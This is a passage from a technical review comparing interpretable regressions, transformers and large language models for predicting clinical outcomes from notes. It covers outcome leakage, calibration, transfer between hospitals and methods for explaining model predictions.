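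Sumsion and colleagues also trained the regression at each hospital and tested it at the other, with AUROCs of 0.927 in one direction and 0.968 in the other. The prediction studies, by Zhan and colleagues and Levy and colleagues, tested their models only on patients from the same hospital or health system as the training patients. A regression that has learned one hospital's phrases could lose accuracy elsewhere, and an LLM that has learned from no local patients may lose less, but neither prediction study can show whether this happens.

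### The effect of long notes

BERT accepts only 512 tokens, which was a serious problem for long notes. In the shoulder study, Floyd and colleagues gave the transformers the last 512 tokens of each note, because clinicians usually put continuing symptoms and treatment plans near the end. The models based on word counts used the whole note. Bio-ClinicalBERT still performed best, which suggests that the end of these notes held most of the information needed for the prediction.

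Heart failure notes were a harder case because some were longer than 60,000 characters. Among other methods, Sumsion and colleagues tried splitting each note into segments and averaging RoBERTa's embeddings of them. Averaging dilutes a single mention of "CHF", while a word count includes it however long the note is.

Models that accept longer texts do not always perform better. The Clinical Longformer that failed to recognise long COVID accepts up to 4,096 tokens. Among the veterans, BigBird and Longformer have the same limit, but BigBird was the best transformer in six of the nine comparisons and Longformer in only one. In one of those six, BigBird only tied with word counts.

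The length of a single discharge summary seems to have little effect on a recent LLM's accuracy. Zhan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite each summary in no more than 250 words, under headings such as diagnosis, symptoms and follow-up plans, and then asked for a prediction from the shortened text alone. The mean AUROC was 0.854, compared with 0.858 for the original summaries, so most of the information the model used to rank patients could fit in 250 words.

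### When a summary gives away the outcome

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with older methods on several tasks. The LLM DeepSeek-V3.1 had an AUROC of 0.979 for whether patients had died in hospital. This is the highest AUROC for deaths that these studies obtained from notes, but it is also the least informative, because the model worked from discharge summaries, which clinicians write once the stay is over and the outcome is known.

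Zhu and colleagues deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased" from the summaries. They acknowledge that the text can still reveal the outcome, and they describe the task as document classification rather than prediction. For example, a summary might describe how doctors withdrew a ventilator after talking to the family. A model that recognises such a passage is detecting a death that has already happened, so its risk score would be of no use to a hospital.

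The same summaries can support a real prediction if the event comes later. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, the best LLM in *ClinicRealm* at predicting readmission within 30 days, had an AUROC of 0.876. But *ClinicRealm* counted a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission, so this figure is not comparable with those from studies that predict readmission alone.

In the cancer study, Zhan and colleagues excluded anyone who had died by the time the summary was available, so the summaries could not include the deaths. But 176 patients in the test data had summaries stating that they were going to a hospice, which nearly gave away the outcome. Of these patients, 149 died within 90 days. Using this information is legitimate because staff know it at discharge, but that also means they have little need for a model to flag these patients.

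When the researchers removed the hospice patients, Qwen3-8B's mean AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.840. Its pooled lead over word counts stayed almost the same, at 0.015, so including these patients had raised both models' scores by about the same amount.

Levy and colleagues took a different precaution in the suicide study. They removed all notes from the last six days of a patient's life, because these may describe the suicide attempt that led to the death. This probably lowered the AUROCs, but it makes them a better measure of how well a model could predict suicide early enough for someone to act.

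Such leaks can also hide a difference between models. If one phrase reveals the outcome, a word-count regression can find it as easily as an LLM can, and both will have an AUROC close to 1, even if one is more accurate than the other on patients whose notes leave the outcome uncertain.

### Larger and newer language models

In the cancer study, Qwen3-32B had a pooled AUROC 0.014 higher (interval 0.008 to 0.020) than Qwen3-8B, which has about a quarter as many weights. Qwen3-32B's mean AUROC of 0.871 was 0.040 above that of the word counts, the largest gap in the study. Zhan and colleagues did not test this gap for significance.

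*ClinicRealm* tests stronger models on a task that avoids the problem of discharge summaries. Zhu and colleagues used notes from the first 24 hours of a hospital stay to predict whether the patient would die before leaving. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 had 0.898, both without being given any labelled patients. GatorTron, a BERT-style transformer that the researchers fine-tuned on the task, had 0.880. GatorTron should have had an advantage, because its developers had already trained it on notes from the same database.

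The evidence from first-day notes is weaker than Zhu and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the leading LLMs "decisively outperform" fine-tuned BERT models on clinical notes. The test data contained 200 patients, 20 of whom died. DeepSeek-R1's AUROC was 0.028 higher than GatorTron's, but moving just one of those 20 patients from the bottom of a model's ranking to the top would raise its AUROC by 0.05.

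*ClinicRealm* also tests its 11 conventional methods only on structured data, so it lacks the comparison that matters most for interpretable models, which is how well they predict from the notes. A logistic regression on the words of the first-day notes might have had an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.89, and the case for using GPT-5 would be much weaker at 0.89.

Neither study compares a word-count baseline with an LLM as capable as GPT-5. Zhan and colleagues test no LLM larger than Qwen3-32B, and Zhu and colleagues test GPT-5 but have no word-count baseline. The strongest LLMs of late 2026 are more capable than any model in either study and may well rank patients better than Qwen3-32B does, so a word-count regression could give up more than 0.04.

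## What does the accuracy gap mean for patients?

In a group of 10,000 patients, 500 of whom will have the outcome, a model with an AUROC of 0.86 identifies about 24 more of the 500 than a model with an AUROC of 0.84. Whether that justifies using a black-box model depends largely on what staff can do for those patients. The gain is also easy to lose. The model with the higher AUROC is less useful if its predicted probabilities are far enough from the actual rates, and moving a note-based model to another hospital has sometimes reduced accuracy more than choosing a simple model would.

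### From AUROC to patients found

A gap of 0.02 is within the range of 0.01 to 0.04 by which language models led word counts in the cancer study by Zhan and colleagues. To convert it into patients, suppose that the scores of the 9,500 patients who will not have the outcome follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the 500 who will have it follow a curve of the same width with a higher average, d. If we pick one patient from each group, the difference between their scores has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

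AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An AUROC of 0.84 requires a d of 1.41, and 0.86 requires 1.53.

A specificity of 95% requires a threshold of 1.645, because 95% of a standard normal curve lies below that point. Either model gives false alarms for the other 5% of the 9,500 patients, or 475 people. The sensitivity is Φ(d − 1.645).

| | AUROC 0.84 | AUROC 0.86 |
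|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 40.6% | 45.3% |
| Patients found, out of 500 | 203 | 227 |
| Patients missed | 297 | 273 |
| False alarms | 475 | 475 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the outcome | 30% | 32% |

Both models miss more than half of the patients who will have the outcome. The largest gap in the cancer study, between 0.831 and 0.871, would mean finding 48 more patients instead of 24.

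Real scores do not follow two neat curves, so these figures are only a guide. *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment* (Menger, Spruit and colleagues, 2019) used clinical notes to predict violence at two Dutch psychiatric institutions. Given the AUROC and specificity at each, the formula predicts that the models would find 37% of the violent admissions at the first and 27% at the second. They found 33% and 34%. The model at the second institution found just as large a share despite its lower AUROC (0.764, compared with 0.797).

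### When 24 more patients justify a black box

Finding a patient is useful only if staff can then do something effective. In the VA's REACH VET programme, flagged patients were 5% less likely to have a documented suicide attempt. If the outcome in the example were a suicide attempt, finding 24 more patients would prevent about one attempt with an effect of that size. Keeping the readable model and raising the programme's effect from 5% to 6% would prevent about two. But if staff had a treatment that prevented half of the deaths among the patients they found, finding the same 24 patients would save 12 lives, and a hospital would need a very good reason to prefer the readable model.

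The number of patients staff can see also limits the gain. In the example, the models flag 678 and 702 patients. If nurses could call only the 200 with the highest scores, they would reach about 95 patients who will have the outcome if they used one model and about 106 if they used the other, a difference of 11.

In *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees on call-takers' notes from emergency calls in Nanning, China, together with each patient's age and sex and the time of the call. They tested the model on 10,191 calls from 2025. The highest-scoring tenth of calls (1,019) included 791 of the 2,464 critical outcomes, or 32%. Even a perfect model could have included only 1,019 (41%) in that tenth, so a service with enough advanced crews for a tenth of its calls would gain more from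 extra crews than from a better model.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what staff do in response. An unnecessary telephone call takes a nurse a few minutes. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, which predicts deaths in neurological intensive care from structured data, found that 69.7% of the patients its model flagged at other hospitals survived. The paper warns against using such a flag alone to decide whether to limit treatment, since limiting treatment after a false alarm could kill a patient who would otherwise have survived.

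### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the patients found and the false alarms in one number:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP (true positives) is the number of flagged patients who have the outcome, FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms, and n is the number of patients. The threshold probability, p, is the lowest risk at which staff think acting is worthwhile. If a hospital would accept five unnecessary calls to reach one patient who would otherwise have come back, its threshold is one in six, or about 17%, and each false alarm offsets 0.2 of a true positive. In the example, a specificity of 95% corresponds to a risk of about 17% with either model, if the model is well calibrated.

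| Policy | Calculation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Call nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Call everyone | 0.0500 − 0.9500 × 0.2 | −0.1400 |
| Model with AUROC 0.84 | 0.0203 − 0.0475 × 0.2 | 0.0108 |
| Model with AUROC 0.86 | 0.0227 − 0.0475 × 0.2 | 0.0132 |

The models differ by 0.0024 in net benefit, which is equivalent to finding 24 more patients in 10,000 with no extra false alarms. If one false alarm cancelled out the benefit of finding one patient, the risk threshold for flagging patients would be 50%. Both models would then flag far fewer people, and the difference would shrink to the equivalent of 11 patients in 10,000. Net benefit doesn't include the cost of installing, auditing and explaining a black box, so a hospital has to weigh that cost against the 24 patients itself.

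The model with the highest AUROC may not have the highest net benefit. *Development and external validation of a machine learning model* tested several methods on structured data from 260 intensive care patients with diabetic kidney disease at a hospital that had supplied no training data. Logistic regression had the highest AUROC (0.761, compared with 0.746 for boosted trees), but boosted trees had the higher net benefit, and the researchers chose them. With so few patients, both differences could be due to chance.

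### Why good rankings can make a worse tool

Suppose the model with the AUROC of 0.86 overestimates every patient's odds of the outcome by a factor of two. Its AUROC does not change, but a patient whose true risk is 9% now gets a prediction of 17%. A hospital that calls everyone with a predicted risk above 17% will then call many patients whose true risk is below that threshold. It will find 317 of the 500 patients who have the outcome and raise 1,123 false alarms. The net benefit is 0.0093, less than the 0.0108 of the well-calibrated model with the lower AUROC, and the nurses have 1,440 patients to call instead of about 700.

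The zero-shot language model in the cancer study made errors of this size when it overpredicted deaths. Choosing the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy does not fix this. Zhan and colleagues found that such cut-offs flagged only 9% of patients when 16% died, and they recommend choosing a cut-off to suit the clinical purpose instead.

In Nanning, the share of calls with a critical outcome fell from 35.3% in the training years to 24.2% in 2025. The model still ranked the 2025 calls well, with an AUROC of 0.808, but its Brier score was 0.188. Predicting the 2025 average risk for every call would have scored slightly better, at 0.183, although nobody could have known that average in advance. Li and colleagues describe the calibration as acceptable, but a dispatcher should not assume the predicted risks are accurate.

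Simple models can also be poorly calibrated on new data. *COMBIO* (2026) builds one-line formulas from a few routine blood tests. Two of these formulas had calibration slopes of 0.69 and 0.70 when applied to intensive care patients in a different database. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

A hospital can often correct this by refitting two numbers, a and b, to the outcomes of its own patients:

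ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

As long as b is positive, this improves the probabilities without changing the AUROC. In *Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures*, recalibrating a model at a new site reduced its Brier score for death within a year from 0.277 to 0.227 and hardly changed how it ranked patients. The correction works equally well on a regression and a neural network, but developers first have to check whether they need it. Seinen and colleagues found calibration results for only 18 of the 145 prediction problems in their review.

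### Moving a model to another hospital

Only two of the 126 studies in that review tested a note-based model on another hospital's patients. Seinen and colleagues report that the AUROC fell by 0.023 to 0.079 in these studies, but the largest loss was greater than 0.079.

In a study of violence on psychiatric wards, Menger and colleagues used a neural method to turn each patient's notes into a dense list of numbers, then classified them with a support vector machine, so nobody could read how the model reached its predictions. They trained a model at each of two institutions and tested it at the other. The imported model's AUROC was 0.075 lower than the local model's at the first institution and 0.121 lower at the second. Of the 247 violent admissions at the second institution, the imported model found 33, with 213 false alarms, while the local model found 83, with 159 false alarms. The two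 institutions' patients differed in age and diagnosis, and their staff used different vocabulary. For example, "colleague" was among the terms most strongly linked to violence at one institution, and "staff" at the other.

These losses are two to twelve times the usual gap between model types. A hospital would therefore do better with a word-count regression that loses 0.04 but is trained on its own patients than with an imported black box that loses 0.075. However, when retrained from scratch at the second institution, the black-box method performed about as well as it had at the first.

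The other study used a more readable model. In *Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes Using Natural Language Processing*, Marafino, Park and colleagues (2018) predicted deaths in hospital among 101,196 intensive care patients at three US hospitals. Their logistic regression used 1,000 words from the notes and 192 features from laboratory tests and vital signs. When trained at one hospital and tested at another, it had AUROCs from 0.854 to 0.923, averaging 0.884. A model trained and tested on all three hospitals together had an AUROC of 0.922. The difference of 0.038 is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost by moving a model to another hospital, because the pooled model learned from more patients and the study does not report how each model did at its own hospital. Adding the words improved the AUROC in all six pairings of hospitals, by 0.021 to 0.077, which means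 much of what the regression had learned from one hospital's wording was useful at another.

The two studies predicted different outcomes from different data, so they can't show which kind of model transfers better. Two 2026 studies come closer to showing this, though their models detect self-harm that has already happened: *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (Chen, Rajaram and colleagues, 2026) and *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Both trained models at the Royal Melbourne Hospital and tested them elsewhere in Victoria, Australia. Fewer than 2% of the notes described self-harm, so both studies relied on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which reflects both the share of flagged notes that are correct and the share of cases the model finds. Guessing would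 score below 0.02, and a perfect model would score 1.

| Model | Study | Royal Melbourne | Latrobe (regional) | Sunshine (suburban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ClinicalBERT | Chen and colleagues | 0.880 | 0.856 | 0.737 |
| Logistic regression with evidence extracted by an LLM | Chen and colleagues | 0.887 | 0.884 | 0.816 |
| Boosted trees on word counts | Rozova and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.78 | Not tested |

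At Latrobe, the word-count model lost 0.06 and ClinicalBERT lost 0.024. Rozova and colleagues found that patients there had more often overdosed on medication, so the importance of words such as "panadol" and "taken" was different. At Sunshine, ClinicalBERT lost 0.143, twice as much as the regression with LLM evidence. Neither the word-count model nor the regression is a clear example of an interpretable model, since the first combines many trees and the second also uses embeddings of the notes.

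Moving the model explains only part of the loss at Sunshine. When Chen and colleagues retrained the regression on Sunshine's own notes, its AUPRC rose only from 0.816 to 0.824. The notes there may be harder to classify, and some of the labels looked doubtful. For example, annotators had not counted some overdoses with stated suicidal intent as self-harm.

The regression's AUROC was 0.985 at both hospitals, but the share of flagged notes that were correct fell from 84% at Royal Melbourne to 71% at Sunshine. AUROC alone would not have shown this drop. When an outcome is this rare, flagging even a slightly larger share of the patients without it adds many false alarms.

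Two further studies of information already in the records suggest that transformers can lose more accuracy than regressions when moved between hospitals. The heart failure regression by Sumsion and colleagues lost only about 0.04 of its AUROC in the harder direction between its two hospitals. *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* used BERT to code injury severity from trauma records, and the model's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.859 at a second hospital. The share of correct codes fell from 90% to 71%, though the paper calls the decrease in AUROC slight. These results don't establish that either kind of model transfers better, and none of the studies moved both kinds between hospitals to predict a future event.

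A model pretrained on a large dataset can still transfer poorly to another hospital. *FoMoH* (2025) took a neural network pretrained on Stanford's structured records and applied it at Columbia University's medical centre, where it did worse than both the same network pretrained on Columbia's records and models built for each task. Columbia's records contained about four times as many events per patient per year. In contrast, *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) reports that embeddings from general-purpose language models transferred well between settings. A model pretrained on ordinary text may depend less on one hospital's recording habits.

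### Performance over time

A model can also become less accurate over time at the same hospital. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared models of suicide risk trained in earlier years with models trained in the same year as the test. After eight years, two of the methods had lost more than 17% of their AUROC, enough to lower an AUROC of 0.83 to below 0.70. A method designed to handle changes over time lost about 8%.

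The self-harm models' performance declined less over time. On Royal Melbourne notes from the four or five years after training, ClinicalBERT's AUPRC was 0.874, compared with 0.880 before, and the word-count model's stayed at 0.84. Retraining them would have taken a lot of work if they had declined, because people have to read the notes to label self-harm. Rozova and colleagues estimate that labelling six years of notes at Latrobe, the amount needed to match the original performance there, took 6,320 hours. Models of death or readmission take much less work to check and retrain because they need no such labelling.

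## Can a black-box prediction be explained afterwards?

Developers can only partly explain a black-box prediction after the fact. Several methods estimate how much each word of a note contributed to the risk score, and deleting those words and rescoring the note gives a rough check of the estimate. These estimates often help developers find flaws in a model, as when Cho and colleagues found that theirs relied on the word "discharge". They are less reliable for explaining one patient's score, because two models that process a note quite differently can yield the same explanation. The reasons that large language models (LLMs) write for their own predictions are easier to read but less dependable. In one recent test, deleting the passages that two LLMs had cited changed their predictions only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as deleting random passages.

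### Attention weights

A transformer already computes attention shares, which look like an explanation. In the earlier example, 53% of the attention for the token "pain" went to "denies". A developer can combine such shares across the model and show a clinician the note with each word shaded by how much attention it received, the darkest words having received the most.

The attention shading shows how much of one token's vector the model mixed into another, but not whether this raised the predicted risk, lowered it or made no difference. By the last layer, the vector for "alone" also carries information from the rest of the note, so heavy attention to "alone" may have little to do with whether the patient lives alone.

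Researchers disagreed in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had built these alternative weights separately for each text, which does not show that a trained model would ever learn them. They added that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Both papers tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer. BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights in each, so its weights are even harder to interpret.

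### LIME

LIME measures how the model's output changes when the note changes, without using the model's internal numbers. It makes many copies of the note with randomly chosen words removed, runs the model on each copy, and fits a small linear model that predicts the score from the words left in each copy. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The clinician sees the words with the largest positive or negative weights, perhaps "falls" with +0.08 and "denies" with −0.05.

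LIME's weights come from a linear imitation of the black box, and Rudin objects that such an imitation can differ from the original. The weights also depend on which words LIME removed, so a second run can produce different ones. This problem is worse for long notes, because a note with 1,000 different words has 1,000 weights to estimate, and a few hundred altered copies are too few to estimate them well.

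Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025), in *TT-XAI*, studied 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones, many longer than 6,000 tokens. They fine-tuned a BERT-type model to identify patients who had stayed in hospital longer than the median. When they used LIME to explain the predictions, irrelevant words often dominated its lists of influential words. LIME also removes words at random, which leaves ungrammatical text, and a model's response to such text may reveal little about how it processes a real note.

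One study let LIME remove only clinical terms, such as drug names, and up to 512 key phrases that another program had picked out. This makes the resulting lists more relevant, but LIME can no longer detect when the model relies on a section heading or stray phrase that is not among the permitted words.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a method of dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The words of the note are the players, and the risk score takes the place of the winnings. The value for word i is its average effect on the score over every order in which someone could add the words to an empty note:

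φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other words, n is the number of words, and f(S) is the model's score for a note that contains only the words in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the n words in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The second is the change in the score when word i is added to S.

Take a note with two parts, "denies" and "chest pain", and two invented models that both give it a risk of 10%.

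| Words in the note | Model that handles negation | Model that adds up words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| "chest pain" | 20% | 15% |
| "denies" | 10% | 5% |
| "denies chest pain" | 10% | 10% |

In the model that handles negation, "chest pain" raises the risk by 10 points if it is added first and has no effect if "denies" is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, +5. "Denies" has no effect if it is added first and lowers the risk by 10 points if "chest pain" is already there, so its value is −5. The two values add up to zero, which is the difference in predicted risk between the full note and an empty one.

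A nurse would see +5 beside "chest pain" for a patient who has none, and might wrongly conclude that the model had missed the negation.

The other model does miss the negation. It adds 5 points for "chest pain" and subtracts 5 for "denies" wherever they occur, so its Shapley values are also +5 and −5. If another patient's note read "denies smoking, reports chest pain", this model would still subtract 5 points for "denies", although the word has nothing to do with the pain. The explanation of the first note doesn't show this. Deleting "denies" from that note and running both models again would distinguish them, because the predicted risk would rise to 15% in this model and 20% in the one that recognizes the negation.

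The number of sets of words to test doubles with each extra word. Twenty words have about a million sets, and a discharge summary has far more than any computer could run, so SHAP programs test a sample and estimate the rest. Someone also has to choose how to remove a word, because deleting it, replacing it with a blank marker and replacing it with a typical word can give different values.

Removing words in combination is still better than deleting them one at a time. If a note mentions falls twice, deleting either mention alone may hardly change the score, so both look unimportant. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), whose test cases include stroke and triage descriptions, found that LIME and two versions of SHAP, which remove words in combination, all identified influential words better than single deletions did.

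### Integrated gradients

LIME and SHAP need only the model's output, whereas integrated gradients uses its internal calculation. A gradient measures how fast the risk changes when one of the numbers in a token's vector changes slightly. The gradient at the actual note can mislead, because a model that is already close to 0% or 100% barely responds to small changes, and every word then looks unimportant. Integrated gradients instead starts from a neutral baseline, typically a vector of zeros for each token, moves towards the real vectors in small steps and averages the gradients along the way:

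IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, F is the model's prediction, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A token's contribution is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its vector.

*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) shows what a clinician would see. In its example, a hypothetical 40-year-old woman has a predicted probability of 0.60 of losing control of her asthma. Below this number is a long list of the codes in her record, each shaded to show whether it raised or lowered the prediction. The list includes prednisone, which doctors use for severe asthma, but also an antifungal tablet and a shoulder complaint. For a clinical note, the same method would shade the words.

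A reader could easily get lost in so many shaded items. The model in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) has one part for vital signs and another for notes, and its display starts with a simpler summary of which part contributed more to the patient's risk and by what percentage. A clinician who wants more detail can then look at the individual phrases or measurements.

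The method's main weakness is its baseline. A vector of zeros does not represent a word, and the inputs between it and the real note do not correspond to any text. A different baseline can give different contributions, and a clinician cannot tell from the shading which baseline the developers chose. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a hospital cannot apply it to an LLM that it reaches only through a company's service.

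### Checking an explanation by deletion

If an explanation is faithful, deleting the words it picks out should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only those words should change it little. Researchers call the two measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

comprehensiveness = average of | f(x) − f(x without r) |

sufficiency = average of | f(x) − f(r alone) |

Here x is the full text and r is the part the explanation cites. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

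Deleting any text may change a prediction, so a test of an explanation should compare the effect of deleting the words it cites with the effect of deleting random words. Suppose an explanation cites "two falls", and deleting those words lowers a patient's predicted risk from 18% to 10%. If deleting two random words changes the prediction by 2 points on average, the cited words affect it four times as much as random ones. If random deletions also change it by 8 points, the cited words matter no more than random ones.

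Studies rank explanation methods differently. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites work from 2020 in which LIME and similar methods gave more comprehensive explanations than attention did. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compared six methods on hospital time series. Integrated gradients and a method that combines attention with gradients were the most faithful, ahead of LIME and SHAP. Attention weights may therefore be useful as part of an explanation, even if they are a poor one by themselves.

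The same study estimated that explaining 137,778 predictions of death would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME, or about 8 seconds and 2 seconds per patient. A clinician could wait that long for one explanation, but regularly auditing every prediction would take a lot of computing time.

Miok and colleagues tested LIME on clinical notes with a deletion curve. They removed the words LIME ranked highest, one by one, and recorded how quickly the predicted probability fell. LIME did better when it could remove only the selected phrases. This is limited evidence about risk prediction because there were few notes, and staff wrote them after the hospital stay whose length the model classified.

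Deletion tests share a weakness with LIME and SHAP because they also run the model on text with parts removed. They can also make a correct explanation look wrong. If a summary describes a patient's fall in three places and the explanation cites one of them, deleting that sentence may not change the score, even though the fall is the main reason for it.

### Explaining a model built on embeddings

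The suicide-risk models of Levy and colleagues feed each note's embedding, a list of 768 numbers, into gradient-boosted trees. The trees' scores change in jumps as the embedding changes, so there are no gradients with which to trace a score back to the note's words.

Levy and colleagues estimated each word's importance indirectly. They calculated Shapley values for the 768 numbers instead of the words to find which numbers most affected the score. They then measured how far each word's own vector was from the note's average at those positions. For example, if the 412th number matters most and averages 0.2 over the note, "alone", with 1.5 in that position, counts as more important than "tablet", with 0.3.

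The table shows the top-ranked words for each transformer, averaged over a random selection of notes.

| Transformer | Six highest-ranked words | Rank of "suicide" |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical Longformer | harm, minute, done, thought, suicide, see | 5 |
| BioClinicalBERT | blood, shift, minute, assessment, assistance, mental | 33 |
| Clinical BigBird | call, name, note, veteran, time, pain | Not in the top 40 |

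Levy and colleagues conclude that the most influential words consistently reflect clinically important themes. Longformer's list fits that conclusion, but BigBird's does not, even though BigBird was most often the best of the three transformers. BigBird may rely on routine wording, such as records of telephone calls, but it is equally possible that the method failed to find what BigBird relies on.

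The method cannot show whether a word affected the score, because a word can be far from the average without having done so. It also does not show whether a word raised or lowered the risk, and it does not involve deleting the word and running the model again. The highlighted notes that Levy and colleagues publish are not the originals. To protect patients' privacy, they had an LLM rewrite the notes while keeping some of the high-ranking words, and then highlighted the rewritten text.

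### Naming the features inside a transformer

Mu and Chen try to explain predictions through concepts instead of words. Their method, CAST, splits a transformer's internal numbers into features that people can try to name, suppresses those that seem to reflect formatting, and calculates how much each remaining feature contributed to a prediction.

A sparse autoencoder does the splitting. This is a small network, which Mu and Chen trained on 200,000 notes from a Boston hospital. For each token, it turns the transformer's vector into 8,192 features, allows only 64 of them to be active, and tries to rebuild the original vector from those 64. Training minimises

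Σₜ ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ Ω(z)

where hₜ is the original vector of token t, ĥₜ is the rebuilt one, and Ω(z) stands for whatever rule keeps most of the features z inactive. With so few features to work with, the network does best if each one responds to something specific, such as mentions of palliative care.

The features come without names, so Mu and Chen used an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to supply them. They gave it the ten passages in which each feature was most active, and it described the feature and assessed whether it was related to mortality. They ran this step three times and treated a feature as an artefact only if all three runs classed it as unrelated to mortality and as either formatting or a leftover from removing patients' identities. About half of the features classed as artefacts in at least one run met this standard.

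During fine-tuning, CAST subtracts the artefacts from each token's vector:

h̃ₜ = hₜ − Σⱼ zₜⱼ wⱼ

The sum covers the artefact features. The activity of feature j at token t is zₜⱼ, and wⱼ is the list of numbers that the feature adds to a vector when it is active. The later layers of the transformer then learn to predict death from what remains.

Each remaining feature receives a contribution score for each patient:

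Aⱼ = Σₜ zₜⱼ (gₜ · wⱼ)

Here gₜ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to token t's vector. The score estimates how much removing feature j from the whole note would change the output. Calculating all the scores for the test data this way took about six minutes, whereas removing the features one by one would need a separate run for each.

Mu and Chen compared this shortcut with actually removing features on 30 notes, with about 180 features per note. The two methods ranked the features in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.976), but the shortcut's estimates of the size of each feature's effect were off by 38% on average. CAST can therefore be trusted to identify the features the model relies on most, but a claim that one feature matters twice as much as another needs to be checked by removing them.

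The task was to predict from discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. About 3.7% of the 49,832 notes preceded such a death. The table gives the AUROCs for one type of autoencoder, which Mu and Chen attached to two transformers at two depths.

| Transformer and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from the text | CAST | Linear model on the features |
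|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.827 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.797 |
| Clinical Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.815 |
| Clinical Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.778 |

CAST did better than ordinary fine-tuning in three of the four settings, by 0.007 to 0.026, and slightly worse in the other. In the setting with the largest gain, deleting the artefacts from the text achieved almost as much. The linear model on the features is the easiest of these methods to follow, but it had the lowest AUROC in all four settings. GPT-4, without any training on the task, had an F-score of 0.324, about the same as the best CAST model at a fixed threshold (0.323). Mu and Chen did not test a regression on word counts, so their results do not show whether a hospital needs a transformer for this task.

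The labels are the least certain part of the explanation. No clinician checked them, and agreement between three runs of the same LLM shows only that it is consistent. One of the features that most increased predicted mortality is labeled "COPD exacerbation" in the main results. The appendix describes the same feature as a general worsening of symptoms, and its sample passage, "temp > 101.5, worsening pain", looks like a standard instruction about when to call a doctor. A clinician who saw the label would look for a lung disease the patient might not have.

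The largest positive contribution in the appendix is even stranger, because it comes from a feature for a soft abdomen, which is a normal examination finding. The feature, which the main results omit, may respond to a stock phrase that the LLM wrongly treated as medical evidence. An auditor could investigate this only because CAST exposed the feature, so the method can be useful even when a label is wrong. But the audit misses part of each vector, because whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct still feeds into the prediction unlabelled.

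### Reasons written by a language model

An LLM can explain its prediction in sentences, for example by writing that a patient is frail, lives alone and has fallen twice. Zhu and colleagues sampled 25 patients for each task and asked five clinicians to rate, from 1 to 5, the reasons given by the LLM that had predicted best. These are the average ratings for reasons based on discharge summaries.

| | Death in hospital | Readmission within 30 days |
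|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and safety | 4.30 | 2.80 |
| Reasoning and completeness | 4.60 | 3.93 |
| Clarity and usefulness | 4.65 | 3.13 |

Deaths were easier to explain, because the summaries describe hospital stays that had already ended in death or survival. Readmission had to be predicted, and its accuracy rating was below the middle of the scale. The clinicians also saw each patient's outcome, and knowing that a prediction was wrong may have made them judge the reasons for it more harshly.

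Zhu and colleagues looked for errors in these 50 cases and in 50 others based on structured data. Sixty of the 100 predictions were false alarms, and in 28% of those at least one clinician found a statement that the record did not support, such as an illness the patient did not have. There was only one missed case, so the study has almost no evidence for its conclusion that faulty logic causes missed cases.

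These ratings measure whether the reasons fit the record and make medical sense, but they cannot show whether the model used them. An LLM writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting one token after another. After giving a high risk, it is likely to continue with a paragraph that a doctor might write to justify that risk. That paragraph could cite frailty and falls even if a template heading had raised the score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly argues that an LLM has no separate information about how it reached its prediction. Asking for reasons can also change the prediction.

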